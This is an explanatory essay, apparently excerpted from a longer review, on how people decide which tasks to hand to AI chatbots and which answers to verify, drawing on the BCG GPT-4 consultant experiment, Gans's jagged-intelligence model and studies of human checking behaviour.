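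## Choosing which tasks to hand over: consultants using GPT-4

Few people have a trained predictor of whether a chatbot will succeed at their work, so they decide for themselves which parts of a job to give it, often before they have seen it try anything similar. The best-known experiment on how this turns out introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier". In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) had 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) do realistic consulting tasks with or without GPT-4. They ran the experiment in spring 2023, released a working paper that September and published the final version in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

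### A new shoe and a clothing company

Each consultant was randomly assigned to one of two kinds of work. A group of 385 invented a shoe for a neglected market and answered 18 questions about launching it, such as how to divide up the customers and what a press release should say. The other 373 worked on a business case about a clothing company with three brands, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders to advise the chief executive which brand to invest in.

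Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly divided the people doing each kind of work into three groups. The first had no AI, the second had GPT-4 in a chat window, and the third had GPT-4 and a short course of videos and documents on writing good prompts. Consultants could improve their bonus by doing strong work, but not by finishing early.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
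| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product tasks: quality, rated 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: right brand recommended | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: how well argued, rated 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the product tasks, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and their work about 32% better. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, reported a 40% gain in an early account. When design students rated the shoe ideas one at a time for creativity alone, the gain was only 12% to 14%.

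On the business case, consultants using GPT-4 were about 19 percentage points less likely than the control group to recommend the right brand. The Henderson Institute's early figure of 23% is the same drop as a share of the control group's success rate.

### A case chosen because GPT-4 got it wrong

The researchers picked both kinds of work with GPT-4's abilities in mind. They tested the product tasks beforehand to confirm that simple prompts produced useful answers. For the business case, they wanted a task that consultants would do well but GPT-4 would do badly without a lot of guidance.

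The researchers started from a case like those BCG uses in job interviews and adapted it over several rounds of testing. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a careful reader of the interviews would find details that changed the conclusion. When they gave GPT-4 the instructions, the data and the interviews, it recommended the wrong brand.

The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people use a model on a task it fails, but not how often consultants encounter such tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single case is a limitation. The experiment also used a 2023 model, GPT-4, and they expect models to become capable of more tasks as they improve.

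Most consultants didn't simply copy GPT-4's recommendation. If everyone who followed it was wrong and everyone else did as well as the group without AI, then about 16% of the untrained GPT-4 users and 29% of the trained ones followed it. The real shares would be higher if GPT-4 sometimes gave the right answer.

### Did the case look as easy as the shoe?

The jagged frontier is about tasks that seem equally difficult to people, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues report no difficulty ratings from the participants. They say they designed the two kinds of work to be of "comparable complexity", which is a judgment by the researchers and the senior BCG staff who helped them. A survey of 11 BCG partners and managing directors confirmed that the tasks used skills that matter in consulting, but did not establish that the tasks were equally hard. The researchers also didn't include the frontier in the plan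 they registered before the experiment.

In the experiment, 16% of the consultants without AI got the business case wrong, which gives a measure of its difficulty for humans. The product tasks have no matching figure because they have no right answers. GPT-4 failed the business case, which about five in six consultants could solve without AI, and this is one example of a jagged capability profile. The error rate doesn't show whether the consultants expected the case to be as easy for GPT-4 as the shoe task.

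The different ways of scoring also exaggerate the contrast. Graders who didn't know the right answer to the business case rated how clear and persuasive each recommendation was, and GPT-4 raised these ratings by 1.0 to 1.5 points. It raised the quality ratings on the product tasks by 1.3 to 1.5 points, so it improved the writing about as much in both kinds of work. But only the business case had an answer that could be wrong, and a plan for a shoe that nobody would buy might still have earned a high rating on the product tasks.

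### Over-reliance or a wrong idea of difficulty

Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, in *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), attributes the failures to over-reliance on GPT-4. This is well supported, because the experiment randomly assigned access to the model and the groups with access did worse. A more specific claim, about difficulty intuitions, is that consultants trusted GPT-4 on the case because it seemed no harder than tasks they knew the model could do.

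The design makes this hard to test. Nobody worked on both the shoe and the case, so the consultants who did the case hadn't just watched GPT-4 succeed at product development. Any impression that it was good at such work must have come from their earlier use of chatbots. Almost everyone with access (97.6%) used GPT-4 at least once, so very few people decided that a task was unsuitable for it. The researchers also didn't report how likely the consultants thought GPT-4 was to get the case right.

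Other explanations fit the results at least as well. Consultants with GPT-4 spent 7 to 12 minutes less on the case, so they may have skimmed the interviews that contained the crucial details. GPT-4's well-written arguments may have persuaded them. They may also have assumed that their employer would not provide a tool that was bad at the job.

To separate these explanations, researchers could ask consultants to rate how hard several cases were and how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one, then let them choose where to use it. If intuitions about difficulty were the cause, consultants would rely on GPT-4 most in the cases they found easy. The consultant experiment is better evidence about the harm from relying on a model for the wrong task than about why people do it.

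### Why training didn't help

BCG says the training covered GPT-4's limitations as well as how to prompt it. Trained consultants did slightly better than untrained ones on the product tasks but were 11 percentage points less likely to solve the business case, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They also spent about five minutes less on the case, a statistically significant difference.

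One possible reason is that the training made GPT-4 more useful and consultants more willing to rely on it, without telling them which tasks to avoid. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes applies equally to the shoe company task and the clothing company task. To solve the clothing case, a consultant needed to know that GPT-4 was likely to miss the meaning of an interview remark when the spreadsheet suggested a different answer.

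### Known answers with gaps between them

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, models this problem mathematically. In the model, all possible questions lie along a line, with similar questions close together. The system has the right answers to questions at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next.

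Right answers vary randomly along the line in a pattern called Brownian motion, so answers to neighbouring questions are usually similar but can be very different for questions far apart. For a question x between two known points a and b, the error is

error(x) = (x − a) × (b − x) / (b − a)

The expected squared difference between the system's answer and the right one is the product of the question's distances to the nearest known point on each side, divided by the distance between those two points. It is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them, where it equals a quarter of the distance between them. Its average across all positions between the two points is a sixth of that distance.

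Gans compares the system to a bridge whose pillars represent known answers and whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length. If a user's questions are equally likely to fall anywhere along the bridge, they fall in a span of 6.8 metres on average (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). The average error is 0.33 in a short span and 1.33 in a long one, which gives an average of 1.13 across this user's questions.

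Using the system for a question is worth 1 − error / q, and not using it is worth 0. The user benefits only when the error is below q, so q is smaller when mistakes do more harm. The table shows the case where q is 1, and a second case where the system has twice as many known points.

| Spans | Average error on the user's questions | Value per question if the user relies on every answer | Value if the user relies only on answers with an error below 1 |
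| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m and 8 m | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 m and 4 m | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With the longer spans, a user who can see only the system's average quality should not use it. A user who could see the gaps would benefit from using it for about 43% of their questions. Doubling the number of known points makes the system good enough to use for every question, so knowing where the gaps are no longer helps. In this model, knowing where a system is reliable matters most when the system isn't yet good enough to use for everything.

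When the known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length, the average error is 1 / (3λ). A user who can't see the gaps should therefore adopt the system only if q is at least 1 / (3λ). Adding points reduces the average error but doesn't make the spacing more even, so some gaps will still be several times longer than others.

Gans's model doesn't include human difficulty, but a user's sense of which questions are hard could serve as a rough signal of where the gaps are. This signal would help if the system's errors followed human difficulty, but it could also do harm. A user who had the gaps backwards and relied on the system only in the 8-metre spans would lose 0.27 per question on average, twice as much as someone who relied on every answer.

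The model illustrates the consultants' problem but doesn't test it. Gans chose Brownian motion to keep the mathematics simple, and real questions don't lie along a line. The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres also depends on a benchmark that counts every span equally, regardless of how many questions fall in it. A benchmark that sampled the user's own questions would give the right average.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a later version of the paper, Gans (2026) applies the gap between accuracy on a test and accuracy in use to organisations. They lose more than a benchmark suggests when the tasks they do most are the ones the system handles worst. For example, a system that gets 95% of drafting tasks right and 60% of tasks that combine a spreadsheet with interviews would score 77.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but only 67% at a firm that does four tasks of the second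 kind for every drafting task. Gans therefore recommends that developers publish results for each category of task, so that organisations can calculate an average for their own work.

### Easy tasks that take longer with AI

A model can also be a poor choice for a task that it does perfectly. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies, with samples totalling 2,691 people, on tasks that people can finish without help in under five minutes. They wrote an easier and a harder version of each of 12 tasks. For example, the easier version of one task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder version was to add a list of seven numbers. Another task was to name one Olympic medallist or, in the harder version, five.

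In the main comparison, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with help. A second sample of 1,001 people, 307 of whom were also in the first, did four tasks each, either alone or with GPT-4o, and rated their mental effort on a seven-point scale. Those working with GPT-4o had to prompt it at least once.

| | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time working alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
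| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved | 56 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Effort working alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

Participants predicted fairly well how long the tasks would take them alone, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they expected. AI saved an average of 8 seconds per task, which was too little to distinguish from chance. On the easier versions, people using AI were 10 seconds slower (70 seconds against 60). If the study included equal numbers of easier and harder tasks, the harder ones took about 127 seconds alone and 102 with AI, a saving of about 25 seconds. People spent more time writing the prompt than reading the answer, even though 41% of the prompts were copies of the instructions.

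Yu and colleagues also asked people to predict how long a task would take with help from another, highly intelligent participant. People expected this help to save about 11 seconds, much closer to what AI actually saved. They therefore expected large savings from AI specifically, not from help in general.

In another study, 498 people could decide for each task whether to use the chatbot. They used it for 38% of the easier tasks and 57% of the harder ones. A separate group was asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, and chose AI for 20% and 46%. People use AI more on tasks that are harder for them, which makes sense because there is more time to save. The gap between the groups is weaker evidence that people underestimate their own use, because the second group gave preferences rather than predictions and the first had a chat window directly below the answer box.

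The third study looked at whether experience corrects the mistake. After completing two tasks with AI, people chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The people who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone had been faster, although they again took longer. Yu and colleagues measured these choices only a few minutes later, and the greater use of AI could be inertia.

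These experiments measure time and effort, not whether people can predict a model's errors. Before comparing times, the researchers removed wrong and careless answers, which were less common with AI (2.3%) than without it (4.7%). Participants also had little reason to care how long the tasks took, so people with a deadline might choose differently.

### Time saved and mistakes made

A simple formula combines the time a task takes with the chance that the model fails. Let T be the time a person would need alone, A the time to ask the model and read its answer, and p the chance that the answer is right. If the person notices every wrong answer and then does the task alone, using the model takes A + (1 − p) × T on average. This is less than T only when

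A < p × T

On the easier tasks in the study by Yu and colleagues, trying the model (A) took 70 seconds and doing the task without it (T) took 60, so even a perfect model would have added 10 seconds. On the harder tasks, the estimates were 102 and 127 seconds, so the model would have to be right more than 80% of the time to save time.

A task that is hard for a person usually takes them longer, which makes help more valuable, but if it is also harder for the model, p falls. The best tasks to hand over are slow for the person and reliable for the model, and a person's sense of difficulty only identifies the slow ones. People can estimate T from their own experience, and Yu's participants did this well. To estimate A and p, they have to time the model and test it on a few tasks of the same kind whose answers they already know.

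The formula overstates the benefit of handing over a task when people miss the model's mistakes, as many of the consultants did. Untrained consultants saved about 6.8 minutes by using GPT-4 on the business case, but were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be wrong. Using it is worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation does less harm than losing 49 minutes of a consultant's time (6.8 / 0.138), and wrong advice to a chief executive about where to invest surely does more.

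GPT-4 made the recommendations more persuasive whether or not they were right, so the consultants could also have read the interviews and chosen the brand themselves, then asked GPT-4 to help write the note. Dell'Acqua and colleagues didn't test this approach. It would have avoided using GPT-4 for the step it was known to get wrong, but a consultant who hadn't seen the researchers' tests would first have had to identify that step.

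## Which answers people check

The consultants who followed GPT-4 on the clothing case could have caught its mistake by comparing the recommendation with the interviews. Verification, or checking a model's answer before acting on it, takes time, and few people can check everything a chatbot writes for them. How much a check is worth depends on four things, and the error rate is only one of them, so expecting the answers to hard questions to be wrong isn't enough reason to check them first.

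### What a check is worth

Value of a check per minute = (error rate × chance of spotting the error × harm avoided) / minutes the check takes

The error rate is the share of answers of this kind that are wrong. The chance of spotting the error is the share of wrong answers that the check would reveal. The harm avoided is the harm the error would have caused if the user had acted on it.

Suppose a user has an hour to check answers, an error does the same harm in any answer, and a check always reveals it. Checking an answer takes 10 minutes if the question looks hard and one minute if it looks easy.

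| | Hard-looking answers | Easy-looking answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers checked in 60 minutes | 6 | 60 |
| Error rate | 15% | 5% |
| Errors found | 0.9 | 3 |

The hard-looking answers are three times as likely to be wrong as the easy-looking ones, but they take ten times as long to check. A user who checks the hard-looking answers therefore finds less than a third as many errors in the same amount of time as one who checks the easy-looking answers.

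If there are only 20 easy-looking answers, the user should check them all first, which takes 20 minutes and finds one error on average. In the other 40 minutes, the user can check four hard-looking answers and find another 0.6 errors on average. That makes 1.6 errors, compared with 0.9 from spending the whole hour on hard-looking answers.

The same numbers determine when an answer is worth checking. Checking an easy-looking answer takes one minute and finds an error 5% of the time, so it is worthwhile if an error would take more than 20 minutes to fix later. A hard-looking answer takes 10 minutes to check and is wrong 15% of the time, so the error would have to take more than 67 minutes to fix.

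### When the hard-looking answers deserve the time

The next table shows the harm prevented in an hour when one assumption changes at a time. The harm from one error in an easy-looking answer counts as 1.

| Change to the example | Checking hard-looking answers | Checking easy-looking answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| The user spots only a quarter of the errors in easy-looking answers | 0.9 | 0.75 |
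| An error in a hard-looking answer does five times as much harm | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| The model gets only 1% of easy-looking answers wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The user spots only half of the errors in hard-looking answers | 0.45 | 3.0 |

A user who spends a minute only rereading an answer could easily miss three errors in four. For example, rereading wouldn't have revealed that GPT-4 had decoded a word as "changed" instead of "chanted". Comparing each answer with the original takes more than a minute, which shrinks the advantage of the easy-looking answers.

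The harm from a wrong answer has little to do with how difficult the question was. A wrong figure in a tax return brings the same penalty whether it came from a hard calculation or a copying slip. The third row of the table applies when someone asks a chatbot hard questions because a lot depends on the answers, and easy ones out of curiosity.

The fourth row matters more as models improve, because checking easy-looking questions finds few errors when a model almost never fails on them. Hard-looking questions become the better ones to check once the error rate on the easy-looking ones falls below 1.5%. On the Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol failed the hardest group almost six times as often as the easiest, so the hard puzzles are the better ones to check unless each takes more than about six times as long to check as an easy one.

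The difficulty of a question is also a poor predictor of how long its answer takes to check. Few people can unscramble "tnelcccerneiumleoes", but anyone can compare its letters with those of "electroluminescence" in a minute or so.

### A worker who gains by not checking

The rule assumes that the person who checks also bears the harm. At work, the employer often bears most of it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system and accept the result, or hand it over and check. A worker who finds an error does the task again without the AI, and may get it wrong too. What the worker gains from checking is

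(1 − p) × φ × [(b + l) × w − C] − V

where p is the chance that the AI is right, φ is the chance that the worker spots an error, b is what the worker gains from success, l is what they lose from failure, w is the chance that they succeed alone, C is the cost of doing the task alone and V is the cost of checking. This is the rule from above with the cost subtracted instead of used as a divisor. The harm avoided, in square brackets, is smaller than b + l because redoing the task takes effort and sometimes fails.

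In the paper's illustrative numbers, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker's payoff is 8 for a success and −6 for a failure, and the employer's is 14 and −12. The employer also bears 30% of the worker's effort. The table uses these numbers for a worker who takes 2.5 units of effort to do the task.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
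| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the task alone | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Accepts the AI's answer unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checks, and is good enough at it to spot 40% of errors | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |

The skilled checker does best by checking, which also benefits the employer. For someone poor at spotting errors, the effort of checking outweighs the benefit, so they do best by accepting everything, and the employer loses. The worker in the second row has no false beliefs about the AI and isn't careless.

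In the model, a worker either always hands over a task or never does, so a small change in skill can switch someone from working alone to relying on the AI. A better AI can therefore make results worse, because people who can't check its work may stop working alone. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share of work handed over, the switch becomes gradual, but the conflict between worker and employer remains. Paying workers for the checking itself reduces the conflict.

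The researchers chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is. The researchers also apply the model to one clinician's readings of 38 medical cases. The clinician was right on 17 cases alone and on 15 with the AI, which took about a third less time. The AI alone was right on 14. By the model's estimate, the clinician spotted 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. It also assumes that the clinician handed over the whole diagnosis instead of reading the case and treating the AI as a second opinion.

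### Judging answers at every level of difficulty

Besides benchmarking 32 models, Zhou and colleagues ran a second study of how well people spot errors in models' answers. Participants recruited on Prolific read answers to the five kinds of question and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

The researchers looked for a safe region, a range of difficulty where models seldom make mistakes and people catch most of those. If people's expectations about difficulty matched the models' errors, easy questions would form such a region. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, two tasks whose answers are simple to check. Elsewhere, participants accepted too many wrong answers at nearly every level of difficulty.

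Participants also did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models made more errors on harder questions. Suppose 10 of 100 easy answers are wrong and people reject six of those 10. If 50 of 100 hard answers are wrong and people still reject only six of them, they accept 44 wrong answers instead of four. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance. They say that users can recognise the hard questions but don't use this knowledge enough to make up for the higher error rate.

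Lack of knowledge could produce the same result. Most participants were not experts, and someone who has never studied chemistry can't tell a wrong answer to a graduate chemistry question from a right one. They may know that the question is hard and still have no reason to reject a particular answer. But participants could have said they were unsure, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why they marked wrong answers as correct.

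Futurism reports that participants in the research misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. That range presumably includes right answers that people rejected, which do less damage than wrong answers they accepted.

The study measures how often people miss errors, but not which answers they choose to check, because the researchers asked participants for a verdict on every answer. In everyday use nobody asks for one, so a participant who spotted a wrong sum in the survey might not have checked it at home.

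### People's own view of what they can verify

Checking answers to hard questions is worth less if people find it harder to spot errors in them. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, asked people whether they could verify a solution from an AI system. For simple problems, 86.4% said yes, compared with 68.2% for difficult problems and 59.1% for complex ones.

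This was a pilot with 23 people from a university campus in Germany, 22 of whom answered the question. The percentages stand for 19, 15 and 13 people, so the last two differ by two people. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and they asked people what they thought they could do without checking whether they could do it.

Participants also considered four mathematics problems, from finding 20% of 150 to planning a factory's production. Among those who consulted ChatGPT, between 88% and 100% believed its answer to each problem, and between 71% and 91% said they could prove it. The paper's most striking result is a gap of 80.8 percentage points on the last problem, where 93.8% of ChatGPT users believed its answer and 13.0% of participants got the problem right. But another table in the paper lists 11 right answers out of 23, or 47.8%, which would make the gap 46 points. Both figures for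 the gap compare the beliefs of ChatGPT users with the accuracy of all participants, including those who didn't use it.

That last problem also shows that a question that looks hard can have a quick check. A factory can make up to 100 units in total. Product A earns 50 per unit and product B earns 30, and the factory can make at most 20 more units of B than of A. Many participants answered 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600. Swapping one unit of B for one of A raises the profit by 20 and still obeys both limits, so that answer is wrong. Repeating the swap leads to the right answer, 100 units of A for 5,000. Most participants rated the problem as complex, but they could have tested their answer in under a minute if they had thought of the swap.

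### What people say prompts them to check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. In one open question, they asked whether people check results from generative AI, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

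About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. Others check when the subject is important, when the result is for work, or when a mistake would embarrass them. Common reasons for not checking were that the task didn't matter, that they trusted the system, or that checking defeats the purpose. One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

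These shares are based on what people thought to mention. Someone who checks odd-looking answers but wrote only "yes" isn't counted in the 11%, so the true share is probably higher. But the 75% may be too high, because people may say they check answers to seem responsible.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, found a similar split, with 38% of participants saying they always verify and 51% saying they do so selectively. One participant said they checked more when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed less logical.

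The first of these reasons is the harm in the rule. The second is closest to difficulty, since people tend to find a question hard when they know little about its subject. Unlike an intuition about difficulty, the third depends on the answer, so a person who follows it will check odd answers and skip smooth ones, however hard the question is.

Using suspicion to decide which answers to check takes no effort beyond reading them, but it misses errors that look plausible. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who rely on it may not check at all when the mistakes are hard to spot. It would work well for Dewey's answer about baby food but badly for its "Absolutely" to the question about chicken salad.

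Lack of time can also keep people from checking answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. Participants had about 20 minutes per session of tasks, and more than half said they didn't have enough time to use the links properly or check claims against the papers. If hard answers take longest to check, people in a hurry may skip those first. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which oversight weakened as tasks became more complex or time ran short.

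In the pilot by Huemmer and colleagues, by contrast, participants were asked how they approach simple, difficult and complex problems, and they said they used more sources and more rounds of checking as the problems got harder. These are self-reports from about 20 people, who may have described what they think they should do.

### Counting clicks and searches

Experiments that record what people do avoid this problem. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT in June 2024, then tried again after seeing examples of follow-up prompts. In the first round, ChatGPT began with a wrong answer 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it nine times. They rarely asked for sources until they saw the examples.

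Over both rounds, participants gave a right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. One question asked how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted the answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking sources. The question resembles the well-known puzzle about rice on a chessboard, so a reader who knows that puzzle has little reason to suspect the answer.

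In four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. People who open sources may already have doubts, so these counts don't show how many errors participants would have caught if they had always checked.

The second part was a larger controlled experiment that recorded whether each participant clicked on a source and how many minutes they spent on each question. To find questions that people couldn't answer from memory, the researchers wrote 32, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Each question had only two possible answers, so people did worse on these 12 than they would have by guessing. The set had no easy questions, so the clicks can't show whether people check answers to hard-looking questions more often.

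In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) also recorded whether people checked answers. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with prepared answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Participants could open the links provided or search the web before answering. One group saw only the answers. Another saw a score for the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step.

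People who saw the diagram searched the web and opened links less than the group without scores. They seem to have used the model's scores in place of outside evidence, though they didn't agree with the model more often. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

An uncertainty score could guide checking better than difficulty does if it were high on the wrong answers. But the scores in this experiment came from the model itself, either from the uncertainty it reported or from the probabilities of its words, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often confident when they are wrong. They deliberately kept such cases to make the test realistic. They also chose only questions that most people couldn't answer, so the experiment can't compare easy questions with hard ones.

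Kelley and colleagues cite a qualitative study of work close to programming, in which Gu and colleagues observed how data analysts verify AI output. The analysts usually followed the steps of the analysis or looked at the data themselves. Such a study can describe how people check, but it isn't designed to measure how the amount of checking changes with difficulty. Kelley and colleagues say there is little research on how people check AI output outside the laboratory.

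### Skipped or missed

These studies support the claim that people miss errors on both easy and hard questions, but they don't show that people skip checking answers that look easy. Akimitsu suggested that reviewers are least likely to check economics problems that look easy, which is plausible, but that experiment included no reviewers. People say they check mostly because of the stakes or because an answer looks odd, and time pressure may lead them to skip checking hard questions.

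To find out which answers people check, researchers could give participants a set of answers to questions ranging from easy to hard, with errors spread evenly across them and too little time to check everything. Participants would first rate how hard each question looks. The researchers would then record which sources participants open, in what order and for how long, and whether they find the error when they look. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of checking time, the set would need some hard questions with answers that are quick to check, such as anagrams, and some easy ones with answers that are slow to check.

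If people skip easy-looking answers but catch the errors when they look, a user could gain a lot by checking a random sample of those answers for a few minutes. If people look and still miss the errors, more checking of the same kind would waste their time, and they would need a better test, such as redoing a sum on a calculator or comparing a summary with the original text.
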